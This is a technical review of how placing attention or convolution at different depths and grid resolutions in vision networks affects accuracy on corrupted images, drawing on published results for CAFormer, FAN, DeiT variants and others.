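CAFormer is more accurate on clean images at every size, so some of its advantage on corrupted images is to be expected. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) reports the same pattern for MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention between positions. Mixer-B/16 has 76.5% clean accuracy and an mCE of 67.4, while the larger Mixer-L/16 has 71.8% clean accuracy and an mCE of 75.8.

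A simple check is to compare networks of different sizes with the same clean accuracy. The ConvFormer and CAFormer results contain three such pairs, each matched in training data and resolution.

| Training data and resolution | Clean accuracy | CAFormer | ConvFormer | Gap in mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, 224 | 84.5% | S36: 44.7 | M36: 46.5 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet-1K, 384 | 85.7% | S36: 42.7 | B36: 48.1 | 5.4 |
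| ImageNet-21K, 384 | 86.9% | S36: 36.8 | M36: 39.0 | 2.2 |

CAFormer has the lower mCE in each pair, although CAFormer-S36 has 39 million parameters and its counterparts have 57 or 100 million. So higher clean accuracy doesn't explain the whole gap.

There is no exact match among the networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and tested at 224 pixels, and the evidence there is weaker. CAFormer-S36 has 85.8% clean accuracy and an mCE of 38.5, while ConvFormer-M36 has 86.1% and 38.4. To compare such networks, we can estimate the mCE of a ConvFormer with any given clean accuracy by drawing a straight line between neighbouring sizes. Take CAFormer-S18 with ImageNet-1K training at 224 pixels. Its clean accuracy of 83.6% lies between the 83.0% of ConvFormer-S18 and the 84.1% of ConvFormer-S36, whose mCEs are 51.7 and 47.1. The estimate for a ConvFormer with 83.6% is

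$$51.7 - \frac{83.6 - 83.0}{84.1 - 83.0} \times (51.7 - 47.1) = 49.2$$

CAFormer-S18 scores 47.4, so 1.8 points of the original 4.3-point gap remain. Ten of the 16 CAFormer results have clean accuracy within ConvFormer's range. The next table gives the remaining gap for each of these ten.

| Training data | Test resolution | S18 | S36 | M36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 224 | 1.8 | 1.8 | out of range |
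| ImageNet-1K | 384 | 2.9 | 5.4 | out of range |
| ImageNet-21K, then 1K | 224 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet-21K, then 1K | 384 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

At 224 pixels, a little less than half of the same-size gap remains on average. The estimates are rough because the paper rounds clean accuracy to a tenth of a point, which alone could move a gap by a few tenths. The gaps of 1.0 to 1.3 points are therefore weak evidence by themselves. Someone who chooses the more robust of two networks of the same size would still get the full reduction of 2.4 to 4.3 points, because that network also has higher clean accuracy.

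### Other differences between the two families

ConvFormer and CAFormer are close to matched pairs, but their training recipes differ. ConvFormer used the AdamW optimiser with a batch size of 4,096. CAFormer did slightly worse with that combination than with a batch size of 1,024, so it was trained with LAMB, an optimiser designed for large batches, at double the learning rate. With ImageNet-1K training, the three larger CAFormers also used dropout, which randomly disables units during training, at a rate of 40% or 50% in the classifier head. The corresponding ConvFormers used none there.

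Neither network in the S18 pair used such dropout. Their listed settings for the main training run differ only in optimiser, learning rate and stochastic depth (the random skipping of blocks), which peaked at 20% for ConvFormer and 15% for CAFormer. This is arguably the best-matched pair, and it has the largest gap at 224 pixels. The paper doesn't report a ConvFormer trained with LAMB, which would show how much the optimiser contributes. Both families used RandAugment, so Mao and colleagues' objection to it applies equally to both.

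The paper reports no repeated runs, but it covers eight separately trained pairs (four sizes, each with two choices of training data), not counting the 384-pixel networks, which are fine-tuned versions of these. If luck alone decided each pair, CAFormer would have a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the direction of the effect, though it could account for much of any single gap. The optimiser could still explain the direction, since it could favour CAFormer in every pair.

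### Which of the late stages matters?

CAFormer has attention in both stage 3 and stage 4, and its paper reports no ImageNet-C results for attention in only one of them. Vasu, Gabriel and colleagues (2023) tested the stages separately in *FastViT*, but on clean images. FastViT is a hybrid for mobile phones, and its convolutional mixer reduces to a single depthwise convolution after training.

| Stages with attention | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Time per image on an iPhone 12 Pro |
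|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 78.9% | 1.3 ms |
| Stage 4 | 10.8 | 79.9% | 1.5 ms |
| Stages 3 and 4 | 12.4 | 81.0% | 3.7 ms |

Attention in each stage adds about one point of accuracy, but in stage 3 it takes much more time because it works on four times as many tokens. The versions with attention are also larger, which may explain some of their gain. Corruption error may not follow the same pattern. Vasu and colleagues point to PVT, a transformer with high clean accuracy that does badly on corrupted images.

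*MambaVision* (2024) compared placements of attention within the late stages. This hybrid uses convolution in its first two stages and combines attention with Mamba, an operator that processes tokens as a sequence, in the last two. Clean accuracy was highest, at 82.3%, with attention in the last half of each late stage. It was 81.9% with attention in only the last quarter, and 81.4% or 81.6% when attention and Mamba alternated. These results favour placing attention near the end of a stage, but they compare attention with Mamba, not convolution.

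There seem to be no published mCEs that compare convolution and attention in the same late stages of a hybrid from 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent experiment measures clean accuracy. Schroeder (2026), in *Where Global Context and Weight Sharing Work in Compact Vision Backbones*, kept all the convolutions of EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, and added an attention branch at three depths. The network multiplies each branch's output by a learned gate that starts at zero, so the modified network initially computes the same function as the original.

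Schroeder trained the networks with and without attention for 88 epochs, starting from the same weights and using identical batches of images. Attention raised clean accuracy from 72.92% to 73.88%. The size of a branch's contribution relative to its input grew with depth:

| Grid | Type of attention | Relative size of the contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 28×28 | Within 7×7 windows | 27.2% |
| 14×14 | Over the whole grid | 45.4% |
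| 7×7 | Over the whole grid | 66.3% |

Schroeder takes this as support for late attention. However, the 28×28 branch applied attention only within small windows, which may be why it contributed less. The matched pair also tests the three branches only together, so a larger contribution at one depth doesn't prove that attention there improves accuracy more. Each network was trained only once, and neither was tested on corrupted images.

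*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) instead switches off individual mixers in trained networks, with DeiT-S and Swin-T as controls. This can measure how much a trained network depends on a particular block, but not how well the network would have done if it had been trained with convolution there from the start.

### Hybrid-DeiT

Hybrid-DeiT, an earlier hybrid, also has attention after convolution, but its published results give little information about corruption error. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) built it by feeding the output of a ResNet-18 into DeiT-Mini, a small plain transformer, and compared it with ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. All three networks have between 21 and 25 million parameters and were trained with the DeiT recipe.

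Hybrid-DeiT scored 1.1 points higher than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points higher on Stylized-ImageNet, which removes objects' original textures but keeps their shapes. It did worse than DeiT-S. The study also used ImageNet-C, but the text does not include the hybrid's score on it.

ResNet-50 trained with the DeiT recipe has a corruption error of 55.6 on ImageNet-C, and DeiT-S has 48.0. If a hybrid also fell between them on this benchmark, its error would be at most 7.6 points lower than ResNet-50's. Bai and colleagues label these scores mCE, but they are probably plain error rates, because their ResNet-50 with a standard recipe scores 57.9. That is close to the mean error of 60.8% reported elsewhere for that network and far from its AlexNet-based mCE of 76.7.

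Hybrid-DeiT is also a poor test of late attention because its convolutional part is a different network from ResNet-50. Another problem is that the hybrid seems to contain nearly all of ResNet-18, since it has about 21 million parameters, while ResNet-18 has about 12 million and DeiT-Mini about 10 million. If so, its attention probably starts on a 7×7 grid, where Srinivas and colleagues found that attention added only 0.2 points to the clean accuracy of ResNet-50 with standard training.

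### AKOrN on CIFAR-10-C

A more recent pair of networks differs in the token mixer of its last block, though the networks themselves are unusual. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, replaced ordinary units with oscillators, and called the design AKOrN. Each oscillator is a short vector $x_i$ of length one. Connected oscillators pull it towards or away from their own directions over several steps:

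$$x_i \leftarrow \mathrm{normalise}\Big(x_i + \gamma \big[\Omega_i x_i + \mathrm{Proj}_{x_i}\big(c_i + \textstyle\sum_j J_{ij} x_j\big)\big]\Big)$$

Here $c_i$ is the input from the previous block, $\Omega_i$ makes the oscillator rotate by itself, and γ is a learned step size. The projection keeps only the part of the pull perpendicular to $x_i$, and the normalisation returns the vector to length one. The connections $J_{ij}$ mix the tokens, either by convolution or by attention between the current oscillators.

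Miyato and colleagues trained one network with three convolutional blocks and another with attention in the third block. They tested both on CIFAR-10-C, only at the highest severity. They also report results for a variant of the attention version with longer oscillators, and for an ordinary convolutional network that repeats its layers in a similar way.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
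|---|---|---|
| AKOrN, all convolution | 88.9% | 83.0% |
| AKOrN, attention in the third block | 91.2% | 86.4% |
| The same, with 4-dimensional instead of 2-dimensional oscillators | 93.5% | 84.0% |
| Ordinary repeated convolution | 93.5% | 83.6% |

The mixed network, which has attention in its last block, gains 3.4 points on corrupted images over the all-convolution network, but it also uses a different update schedule. The all-convolution network updates its oscillators three times in each block, while the mixed network updates them six, four and two times in successive blocks, so its early convolutional blocks run more updates. Without an all-convolution network on the same schedule, we can't say how much of the gain comes from attention. The table gives one figure per network and no measure of variation between runs.

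The gain also looks much like a general rise in accuracy, because error falls by a similar proportion on clean images (from 11.1% to 8.8%, a 21% reduction) and corrupted images (from 17.0% to 13.6%, a 20% reduction). Retention rises only slightly, from 93.4% to 94.7%.

Other design choices matter nearly as much as the token mixer. Lengthening the oscillators from two to four dimensions lowers accuracy on corrupted images by 2.4 points, although it raises clean accuracy. The four-dimensional network has almost the same clean accuracy as ordinary repeated convolution and is only 0.4 points better on corrupted images. Late attention raises accuracy on CIFAR-10-C but lowers it under adversarial attack, where the all-convolution AKOrN classifies 58.9% of images correctly and the version with attention in its third block classifies 51.6%.

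## Does attention in the early stages help or hurt?

The answer depends on whether "early" refers to depth or resolution. Replacing the first attention blocks of a transformer with convolution barely changes its mCE, so attention at the start of a network seems to add little robustness. Attention on a fine grid may reduce robustness. In a set of small transformers from 2021, moving two of the twelve blocks from a 14×14 grid to a 28×28 grid raised mCE by about five points. However, the networks with finer grids also had smaller patches and narrower blocks, so resolution may not explain the whole increase.

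### FAN-ViT and FAN-Hybrid

FAN-ViT is a plain transformer that adds channel attention to each block. FAN-Hybrid uses the same blocks but puts ConvNeXt blocks before them. Zhou and colleagues designed the hybrid after grouping the tokens of a trained FAN by similarity. Clear groups appeared mainly in the later blocks, which suggested that the earlier blocks extract local patterns, as convolution can. The hybrid also processes large images more efficiently, so they used it to detect objects and to label every pixel in street scenes.

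The code shows how much attention the hybrid gives up. According to flowvision, a model library that includes an adapted version of the original code, the layouts are:

| Size | FAN-ViT | FAN-Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| S | 12 attention blocks | 6 convolution blocks, then 10 attention blocks |
| B | 18 attention blocks | 6 convolution blocks, then 16 attention blocks |
| L | 24 attention blocks | 8 convolution blocks, then 22 attention blocks |

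All the attention blocks in both families work on a 14×14 grid. FAN-ViT downsamples the image to that grid with a stem of four 3×3 convolutions, and FAN-Hybrid does so with convolution blocks at 56×56 and 28×28. The hybrid has two fewer attention blocks and several more convolution blocks. Since neither network uses attention at high resolution, the comparison tests attention that is early only in terms of depth.

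The next table gives the results for networks trained on ImageNet-1K in 2022. In each cell, FAN-ViT comes first and FAN-Hybrid second.

| Size | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 28 / 26 | 5.3 / 6.7 | 82.5 / 83.6 | 47.7 / 47.8 |
| B | 54 / 50 | 10.4 / 11.3 | 83.6 / 83.9 | 44.4 / 45.2 |
| L | 81 / 77 | 15.8 / 16.9 | 83.9 / 84.3 | 43.3 / 43.0 |

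(Another table in the same paper gives the two S networks 82.9% and 83.5% clean accuracy.)

On average, the hybrid's mCE is 0.2 points higher, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (Guo, Stutz and Schiele, 2023) reports an mCE of 46.1 for FAN-B-Hybrid instead of 45.2, and that 0.9-point discrepancy for one network is larger than any gap between the two families.

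Replacing the first attention blocks with convolution did not raise mCE noticeably, so convolution seems able to take their place. But this is a mild test, because the hybrid gives up only a sixth of the attention blocks in the S network and a twelfth in the L network. It also uses 7% to 26% more computation, so the extra convolution blocks may have made up for a real loss in robustness.

The hybrid is 0.3 to 1.1 points more accurate on clean images. Networks with higher clean accuracy usually have lower mCE, but the hybrid does not. In the two pairs with equal clean accuracy, the network without convolution blocks has the lower mCE. At 83.9% accuracy, FAN-L-ViT has an mCE of 43.3 and FAN-B-Hybrid 45.2. At 83.6%, FAN-B-ViT has an mCE of 44.4 and FAN-S-Hybrid 47.8. But the FAN-ViT in each pair is much larger, with 81 million parameters against 50 million and 54 million against 26 million,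 so its size could explain the difference.

The hybrid's extra accuracy does carry over to difficult photographs. Its accuracy is 4.2 to 4.8 percentage points higher than FAN-ViT's on ImageNet-A and 0.1 to 1.1 points higher on ImageNet-R.

### Similar totals, different weaknesses

The two families have similar mCEs but fail on different corruptions. The table shows FAN-Hybrid's accuracy minus FAN-ViT's, in percentage points.

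| Corruption | S | B | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | +3.5 | +1.6 | +3.3 |
| Shot noise | +3.7 | +2.1 | +3.8 |
| Impulse noise | +3.2 | +0.6 | +2.6 |
| Frost | +1.2 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Glass blur | −1.1 | −2.5 | −0.4 |
| Fog | −2.1 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| Contrast | −3.4 | −2.1 | −0.1 |
| Pixelation | −2.5 | −4.8 | −3.2 |

At every network size, the hybrid is better on all three kinds of noise and worse on pixelation. In the smallest pair, FAN-T-ViT and FAN-T-Hybrid, the hybrid is 8.8 points worse on pixelation. Four separately trained pairs show the same pattern, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The hybrid would be the better choice for a camera that produces noisy images, and FAN-ViT would be better for heavily pixelated images, even though their mCE scores are nearly the same.

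We can't say which change in the network causes this pattern. The hybrid has fewer attention blocks, more convolution and a different stem, and any of these could affect how it responds to noise or pixelation.

### Changing attention at different depths

Guo and colleagues provide some evidence about the effect of depth within FAN-B-Hybrid. Attention in this network tends to concentrate on a few tokens, and corruption can change which ones. To make attention more stable, they mixed a weighted average of the surrounding tokens into each token before attention. They applied this step to different parts of the network.

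| Layers with the averaging step | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 46.1 |
| First 30% | 84.1% | 45.7 |
| Remaining 70% | 84.3% | 45.0 |
| All | 84.3% | 44.9 |

Guo and colleagues consider the improvement marginal in the shallow layers and large in the deeper layers, but the deeper group contains more than twice as many layers. The step lowers mCE by nearly the same amount per tenth of the network in both groups, about 0.13 points in the shallow group and 0.16 in the deeper group. Once the deeper layers have the step, adding it to the shallow layers lowers mCE by only another 0.1 points. The experiment is thus weak evidence that early attention matters less, and it concerns how to repair attention rather than whether to replace it with convolution.

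### Moving attention to finer grids

Mao and colleagues (2021) tested resolution more directly. They built five variants of DeiT-Ti, also with twelve blocks, but put some of those blocks on finer or coarser grids. The bracketed numbers are the block counts on the 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7 grids.

| Blocks per stage | Multiply-adds (billions) | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 12, 0], DeiT-Ti | 1.3 | 72.2% | 71.1 |
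| [0, 0, 10, 2] | 1.2 | 74.8% | 66.9 |
| [0, 2, 10, 0] | 1.5 | 73.8% | 76.4 |
| [0, 2, 8, 2] | 1.4 | 76.4% | 71.5 |
| [2, 2, 8, 0] | 3.4 | 73.4% | 76.8 |
| [2, 2, 6, 2] | 3.4 | 76.4% | 71.6 |

Moving two blocks from 14×14 to 28×28 raises mCE from 71.1 to 76.4, or from 66.9 to 71.5 in networks that also have two blocks at 7×7. Clean accuracy improves by 1.6 points in both cases, so the change would look beneficial to someone who tested only on clean images. Moving two more blocks to 56×56 adds just 0.4 or 0.1 points of mCE, although it more than doubles the computation.

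Blocks on the coarsest grid have the opposite effect. Moving two blocks to 7×7 lowers mCE by 4.2, 4.9 or 5.2 points, depending on the rest of the layout. The two effects nearly cancel in [0, 2, 8, 2], which has almost the same mCE as DeiT-Ti and 4.2 points more clean accuracy. The paper gives one result per network, but the repeated comparisons agree closely, so the main differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

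In another experiment in the same paper, Mao and colleagues trained DeiT-Ti with different numbers of attention heads, which changed its accuracy without changing its grid. The results show how much of each effect clean accuracy does not explain.

| Network | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti with 6 heads | 73.4% | 68.5 |
| [2, 2, 8, 0] | 73.4% | 76.8 |
| DeiT-Ti with 8 heads | 73.9% | 67.7 |
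| [0, 2, 10, 0] | 73.8% | 76.4 |
| [0, 0, 10, 2] | 74.8% | 66.9 |

At nearly equal clean accuracy, the two networks with attention on fine grids and none at 7×7 have an mCE more than eight points higher. The direct comparison with DeiT-Ti understates this harm because the gain in clean accuracy hides part of it. The network with two blocks at 7×7 has an mCE 0.8 points lower than the eight-head DeiT-Ti and clean accuracy 0.9 points higher, which is no more than we would expect from the trend between six and eight heads. The coarse grid may help simply by making the classifier better in general.

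Mao and colleagues conclude that more blocks at high resolution make a network less robust, but the details differ between kinds of robustness. Under FGSM, a one-step adversarial attack, DeiT-Ti classifies 22.3% of images correctly. Accuracy barely changes with two blocks at 28×28 (22.0%), then drops to 17.0% with two more at 56×56. By contrast, nearly all of the increase in corruption error comes with the blocks at 28×28. On ImageNet-A, the network with the most high-resolution attention, [2, 2, 6, 2], has the highest accuracy of the six networks, at 11.2% against 7.3% for DeiT-Ti.

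### Patch size and channel width

Changing the grid also changed the patch size, which is 16×16 pixels in DeiT-Ti but 8×8 in a network that starts at 28×28. Larger patches could reduce noise before the first attention layer. If the stem simply averaged each patch, independent pixel noise would shrink to a sixteenth of its size in a 16×16 patch but only to an eighth in an 8×8 patch. A trained stem does more than average, however. The published results for the six networks also don't give separate scores for each corruption, so we can't check whether noise accounts for the rise in mCE.

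FAN-Hybrid starts with 4×4-pixel patches and still handles noise better than FAN-ViT, so small patches don't always make a model less robust to noise. But convolution blocks process those patches before attention does, which may prevent the harm.

The blocks also have different widths. Mao and colleagues use 48 channels at 56×56, 96 at 28×28, 192 at 14×14 and 384 at 7×7. A standard transformer block with *C* channels has about 12*C*² weights, so doubling the width quadruples the number. By this estimate, the blocks have the following totals:

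| Blocks per stage | Weights in the blocks (millions) |
|---|---|
| [0, 0, 12, 0], DeiT-Ti | 5.3 |
| [0, 0, 10, 2] | 8.0 |
| [0, 2, 10, 0] | 4.6 |
| [0, 2, 8, 2] | 7.3 |
| [2, 2, 8, 0] | 3.8 |
| [2, 2, 6, 2] | 6.5 |

Moving two blocks to 7×7 gives DeiT-Ti 50% more weights, which could explain its better results on both clean and corrupted images. Moving blocks to 28×28 removes weights, but this is a less convincing explanation for the higher mCE there, because clean accuracy rose. Still, the experiment doesn't rule out that a narrow block is less able to separate a signal from its corruption.

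The most important limitation for hybrid design is that all six networks are pure transformers, so the experiment can't show whether convolution would have done better on the 28×28 grid. FAN-Hybrid offers an indirect comparison. Its convolution blocks at 56×56 and 28×28 left mCE almost unchanged relative to FAN-ViT, whereas attention at 28×28 raised the mCE of DeiT-Ti by 5.3 points. This suggests that attention on a fine grid, rather than the grid alone, causes the harm. The comparison can't establish this, because FAN-Hybrid and DeiT-Ti also differ in size, stem and block design.

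### PVT, Swin and PiT

Several well-known transformers also apply attention at high resolution. PVT and Swin start on a 56×56 grid. PiT, which reduces its grid by pooling, starts on a 27×27 grid. Mao and colleagues tested all three alongside DeiT-S, which applies attention only on a 14×14 grid.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
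| DeiT-S | 22.1 | 4.6 | 79.9% | 54.6 |
| PVT-Small | 24.5 | 3.8 | 79.9% | 66.9 |
| Swin-T | 28.3 | 4.5 | 81.2% | 62.0 |
| PiT-S | 23.5 | 2.9 | 80.9% | 52.5 |

PVT-Small has the same clean accuracy as DeiT-S but an mCE 12.3 points higher. The gap persists in larger networks, where PVT-Large has 81.7% clean accuracy and an mCE of 59.8, while DeiT-B has 82.0% and 48.5. Swin-T is more accurate than DeiT-S on clean images but 7.4 mCE points worse on corrupted ones. Zhou and colleagues found a smaller gap of 3.4 points between Swin-T and their ViT-S trained with the DeiT recipe.

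These results are weaker evidence against attention at high resolution because neither PVT nor Swin uses ordinary attention there. PVT saves computation by taking its keys and values from a downsampled copy of the feature map, and Swin restricts attention to windows. Restricting attention can itself reduce robustness. When Mao and colleagues made DeiT-Ti's attention local without changing its grid, mCE rose from 71.1 to 76.9. The six variants of DeiT-Ti avoid this problem. Going from [0, 2, 10, 0] to [2, 2, 8, 0] adds 1.9 billion multiply-adds, which matches the cost of two blocks of full attention with 48 channels on a 56×56 grid.

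PiT is a counterexample to any simple rule against high-resolution attention. It uses full attention on its 27×27 grid, yet PiT-S has a lower mCE than DeiT-S. PiT-Ti also has a lower mCE than DeiT-Ti (69.1 against 71.1), and PiT-B is about level with DeiT-B (48.2 against 48.5). PiT's blocks on a 7×7 grid may help, as in the [0, 2, 8, 2] network, where the benefit of the coarse grid offset the harm of the fine one. The overlapping 16×16-pixel patches in PiT-S and PiT-Ti may also help, because they give a finer grid while each token still covers as many pixels as in DeiT. If the overlap explains PiT's robustness, small patches may have caused much of the harm in the DeiT-Ti experiment.

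### Attention first and convolution last

The most direct test of early attention would be to measure the corruption error of a hybrid with attention in its high-resolution stages and convolution after them. No published study seems to have done this, although a less prominent paper may have. The CoAtNet search excluded this order from the start. The other placement experiments on hybrids, including those from 2024 and 2026, measured clean accuracy.

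Computation is one reason for the gap. In *Transformed CNNs*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2021) converted some of the 3×3 convolutions in trained ResNets into attention layers, which began as close approximations of the original convolutions and could then learn other patterns. They converted only convolutions in the last stage, to limit computation.

d'Ascoli and colleagues' method raised the ImageNet-C accuracy of ResNet50-RS, a ResNet-50 with an updated design and training recipe, from 36.8% to 48.0%. An unknown share of this 11-point gain comes from extra training rather than late attention. The original network trained on 160-pixel images, while the converted one trained for 50 more epochs at 224 pixels, the resolution of the ImageNet-C test. Fine-tuning the network without attention raised its clean accuracy from 78.8% to 80.4%, compared with 81.0% with attention, but their table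 of ImageNet-C results doesn't include this control.

Full attention at high resolution takes a manageable amount of computation in a small network. The [2, 2, 8, 0] transformer has full attention at both high resolutions and requires 3.4 billion multiply-adds, fewer than DeiT-S. A useful experiment would be to train a ConvFormer with attention only in stages 1 and 2 and compare it with a CAFormer and an all-convolution network trained with the same recipe. Keeping the stem and channel widths fixed would separate the effect of attention from the effects of patch size and width.

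Later research on FAN has kept convolution first and improved robustness in other ways. Guo and colleagues lowered the mCE of FAN-B-Hybrid from 46.1 to 43.7 by combining the averaging step with a training penalty that makes tokens attend to different parts of the image. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Attentional Networks with Self-emerging Token Labeling*, reached 42.1 with FAN-L-Hybrid, compared with 43.0 in the original paper. In their 2023 survey, Wang and colleagues wrote that researchers still needed to investigate how far self-attention layers can improve corruption robustness.

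## What does attention do to a corrupted signal at different depths?

In most layers of a trained vision transformer, attention makes tokens more alike, and this smoothing can cancel noise. In the first layers of ViT, attention makes tokens less alike. This pattern fits designs that put convolution first and attention last. But smoothing can't explain why transformers also cope better with blur, because a blurred image has already lost its fine detail.

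### How averaging reduces noise

Each attention output is a weighted average of the values, with positive weights that add up to one. Suppose a corruption adds independent noise of variance $v$ to every value and the weights stay fixed. The noise variance of the output is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_i) = v \sum_j a_{ij}^2$$

With 16 tokens and equal weights, the noise variance after averaging is 16 × (1/16)² × $v$, or $v$/16. If one token has a weight of 0.7 and the other fifteen have 0.02 each, the sum of squares is 0.49 + 0.006, so about half of the noise variance remains. For *n* tokens, the sum of squares lies between 1/*n* and 1, so averaging never increases this kind of noise.

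Convolution has no such limit, because its weights can be negative and need not add up to one. The blur with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ reduces the variance from $v$ to 0.375$v$, but an edge filter with weights −1, 0 and 1 increases it to 2$v$.

Equal weights remove the most noise, but they can also erase the signal. Suppose eight tokens show a dog and have the value 1, and eight show grass and have the value −1. Averaging all sixteen equally gives 0. If a dog token instead attends equally to only the eight dog tokens, its output stays at 1 and the noise variance falls to $v/8$.

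Two assumptions behind this calculation often fail. Noise in different tokens may be correlated, either because the corruption is smooth or because earlier layers have already mixed the tokens. If every pair of tokens has correlation ρ, the remaining variance is

$$v\Big[\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_j a_{ij}^2\Big]$$

Averaging 16 tokens with equal weights reduces the noise variance from $v$ to 0.06$v$ if the noise is uncorrelated between tokens, but only to 0.53$v$ if the correlation ρ between any two tokens' noise is 0.5. If ρ = 1, as when a whole image gets brighter, averaging doesn't reduce the variance at all.

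Corruption also changes the attention weights. Guo and colleagues found that FAN's attention concentrates on a few unstable tokens, and they measured very little similarity between its attention on clean and corrupted ImageNet images. Weights this concentrated also do very little averaging across tokens.

In the same study, a fixed 3×3 average before attention lowered FAN-B-Hybrid's mCE by 0.5 points but also reduced clean accuracy by 0.3 points. A 5×5 average lowered mCE by 0.6 points and clean accuracy by 1.2 points. The training penalty by itself lowered mCE more, by 1.7 points.

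### High and low frequencies in ViT and ResNet

A feature map can change slowly from token to token, like a gradual shift from dark to light, or quickly, like a checkerboard. The Fourier transform splits the map into patterns ranging from frequency 0, which is constant, to frequency π, which alternates at every token. *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, 2022) measured the log amplitude at π minus the log amplitude at 0 after each layer of trained networks.

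In a ViT trained on ImageNet, attention lowered this difference in nearly every layer. The per-position networks raised it, as did ResNet's convolutions. PiT and Swin generally behaved like ViT. Park and Kim conclude that attention is a low-pass filter, which weakens fast patterns, and convolution is a high-pass filter.

The conclusion about convolution is less certain. A per-position network raises high frequencies without mixing positions, so something other than spatial mixing can produce the effect. Convolution can also learn to smooth. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) examined CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, after fine-tuning for adversarial robustness. The convolution that turns patches into tokens had become a low-pass filter. The first attention block had developed almost the same attention pattern for every image, so its attention weights changed little when the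 input changed.

Attention in ViT's first layers is an exception to the smoothing pattern because it amplifies high frequencies, as convolution does. Park and Kim regard this as possible evidence for hybrids with early convolution. A weighted average can have this effect when tokens copy from a few distinctive ones. For example, suppose four tokens have values 1, −1, 0 and 0. If the first two attend almost entirely to themselves, the third to the first and the fourth to the second, the output is close to 1, −1, 1, −1. Each output is still a weighted average, but the amplitude of the highest-frequency pattern nearly doubles.

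Park and Kim also added random noise to images, one narrow frequency band at a time, and measured how much accuracy fell. ViT was vulnerable to low-frequency noise and ResNet to high-frequency noise. However, the experiment compared whole networks, and frequencies in an image differ from frequencies on the token grid. With 16×16-pixel patches, the finest pattern the grid can represent repeats every 32 pixels. Noise that changes from pixel to pixel varies within each patch, so ViT's resistance to it may come partly from the stem.

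Attention in ViT tended to reduce the variance of the feature map across positions, while ViT's per-position networks and ResNet's convolutions increased it. Variance generally grew with depth, and in ResNet it peaked at the end of each stage, which is why AlterNet has attention there. Swin's third stage did not fully fit the pattern, because attention held the variance down at the beginning but not at the end. Variance across positions also includes real differences, such as those between a dog and the grass around it, so lower variance does not prove that a layer has removed noise.

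One of Park and Kim's experiments links the amount of averaging to corruption robustness more directly. They restricted ViT's attention to small neighbourhoods and trained it on CIFAR-100. Neighbourhoods of 3×3 and 5×5 tokens gave similar clean error, but the 5×5 network was significantly more robust on CIFAR-100-C. Averaging over more tokens could explain this by removing more noise, but a larger neighbourhood also gives each token more context.

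### Pure noise as input

To test noise removal, Zhou and colleagues fed networks pure Gaussian noise instead of images and measured the size of the resulting features after each block. In ResNet-50, the noise shrank when the network downsampled the feature map and levelled off over the convolution blocks in between. In ViT-S and FAN-S, it kept shrinking over the attention blocks, and the total reduction was larger. The decline was steep in the middle blocks, where the tokens also formed fewer, clearer groups.

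Zhou and colleagues explain this as a form of clustering, in which attention moves each token towards an average of similar tokens, as in the example of the dog and the grass. They derive a formula similar to attention's from one step of a clustering algorithm, under assumptions such as every cluster having the same spread.

The test has a weakness, which is that a network that erased every input would do perfectly, because pure noise contains nothing worth keeping. The drop at ResNet-50's downsampling layers fits the averaging calculation, but another result in the same paper fits it less well. Replacing average pooling in an improved ResNet-50 with strided convolution, which downsamples with learned weights, lowered mCE from 63.1 to 61.6. Clean accuracy also rose by 0.4 points, which may account for some of the improvement.

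### The low-pass theorem

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, proved a general result about repeated attention. They split each channel $z$ of a feature map into its mean over all tokens, $D(z)$, and the remainder, $H(z)$. In their definition, a matrix $A$ is a low-pass filter if repeated application makes the remainder vanish relative to the mean:

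$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{\lVert H(A^t z)\rVert}{\lVert D(A^t z)\rVert} = 0$$

Repeated multiplication by a softmax attention matrix shrinks everything in a feature map except its constant part, whatever the queries and keys. Each row of the matrix sums to 1, so a constant feature map passes through unchanged, with eigenvalue 1. All the entries are positive, so by the Perron–Frobenius theorem every other eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in absolute value.

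For example, suppose attention updates two tokens so that each new value is 0.7 times the token's own value plus 0.3 times the other's. If the values start at 3 and 1, they become 2.4 and 1.6 after one round of attention, then 2.16 and 1.84 after a second. The mean stays at 2, while the difference is multiplied by 0.4 each time.

The theorem is weaker than the name "low-pass" suggests. It counts everything except the mean as high-frequency, even a gradual change from one side of the image to the other. It also describes a limit and not a single layer. For one layer, Wang, Zheng and colleagues prove only that attention multiplies the remainder by at most

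$$\lVert W_V \rVert \sqrt{\frac{n e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha} + n - 1}}$$

where $W_V$ is the value matrix and α is the largest absolute attention score. The square root is never less than 1, so the bound guarantees shrinkage only when the value matrix is small enough. The rise in high frequencies in ViT's first layers is thus compatible with the theorem.

In real blocks, the residual connection adds the input back to the output. This pushes the upper bound above 1, so the remainder no longer has to vanish. The per-position network multiplies the bound by another factor, which can also exceed 1. Wang, Zheng and colleagues still argued that these parts amplify the mean and the remainder alike, so a deeper network must keep diluting its high frequencies.

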